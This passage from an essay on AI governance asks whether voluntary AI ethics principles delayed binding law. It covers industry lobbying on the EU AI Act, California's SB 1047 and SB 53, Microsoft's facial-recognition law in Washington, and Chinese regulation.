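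In *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, Du (2025) found that binding legislation accounted for 37.9% of the references to regulatory approaches in Chinese policy documents, and that this emphasis grew by 50% between 2017 and 2024. These counts do not measure how strictly officials enforce the rules, but the dates alone make it unlikely that ethical norms delayed Chinese regulation for long. The Chinese rules also serve purposes, such as controlling public opinion, that many Western drafters of AI principles would reject.

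### Companies and the laws that would bind them

Several companies have lobbied against laws that would have enforced principles they had published or helped to write. In 2019 Digitaleurope, whose members included Google and Microsoft, saw little need for stricter AI laws, according to Klöver and Fanta. Time magazine later reported that in 2022 OpenAI, whose charter promised a focus on safety, told EU officials that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, arguing that the risk depended on how customers used it. The argument is reasonable, but accepting it would have moved most of the legal burden from OpenAI to its customers.

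In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for developers of large general-purpose models, initially without penalties. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had lobbied against strict rules for such models, arguing that the rules would hurt European firms competing with American ones. The three governments were openly trying to replace binding law with soft law. They failed, and the Act imposes binding duties on those developers.

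California's lawmakers came closer to turning companies' own promises into law. In May 2024 OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic were among the companies that promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. SB 1047, a California bill considered that summer, would have required similar safety plans for the most expensive models and let the state's attorney general sue. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Anthropic asked for changes, including less enforcement before harm had occurred. After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

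Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by the risks of their use. A year later he signed the narrower SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Company opposition may have contributed to the delay. But Newsom did not justify the veto by saying that the Seoul promises made SB 1047 unnecessary, and those promises later served as a model for SB 53.

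A company can also lobby for a law based on its principles. Microsoft published principles for facial recognition in December 2018 and asked for legislation, warning that without it companies would compete by lowering their standards. In 2020 it supported a law in Washington State that requires human review of important decisions and, in most cases, a warrant for continuous surveillance. The bill's sponsor, a state senator, also worked for Microsoft. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted a moratorium on the technology instead. The law made some of Microsoft's principles binding, but it also let the police keep using a kind of product that Microsoft sold.

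Companies can also try to delay a law. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. In November the Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Those requirements include human oversight (Article 14), which an expert group that included an Airbus representative had endorsed in 2019.

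### Delay in some places, preparation in others

In the EU, the record supports both views. Work on the guidelines interrupted work on law for some months, and industry members weakened the text. But the Commission then based much of the AI Act on the guidelines, and most of the red lines left out of the guidelines became bans or duties. Wagner's fear that European ethics would remain a substitute for law has not come true, although lawmakers made some of the principles much narrower.

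Delay better describes the United States as a whole. Companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Congress has still not passed a general law on AI safety. The critics would expect this, but disagreement between the parties and fear of falling behind China might have prevented a law even if no company had promised anything. California turned voluntary promises into law within 16 months of the Seoul summit. The Chinese government issued ethical norms and binding rules at about the same time.

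The best evidence that companies slowed regulation concerns direct lobbying over the content of bills and the dates when laws apply. There is much less evidence that lawmakers held back because they read a company's principles and believed them.
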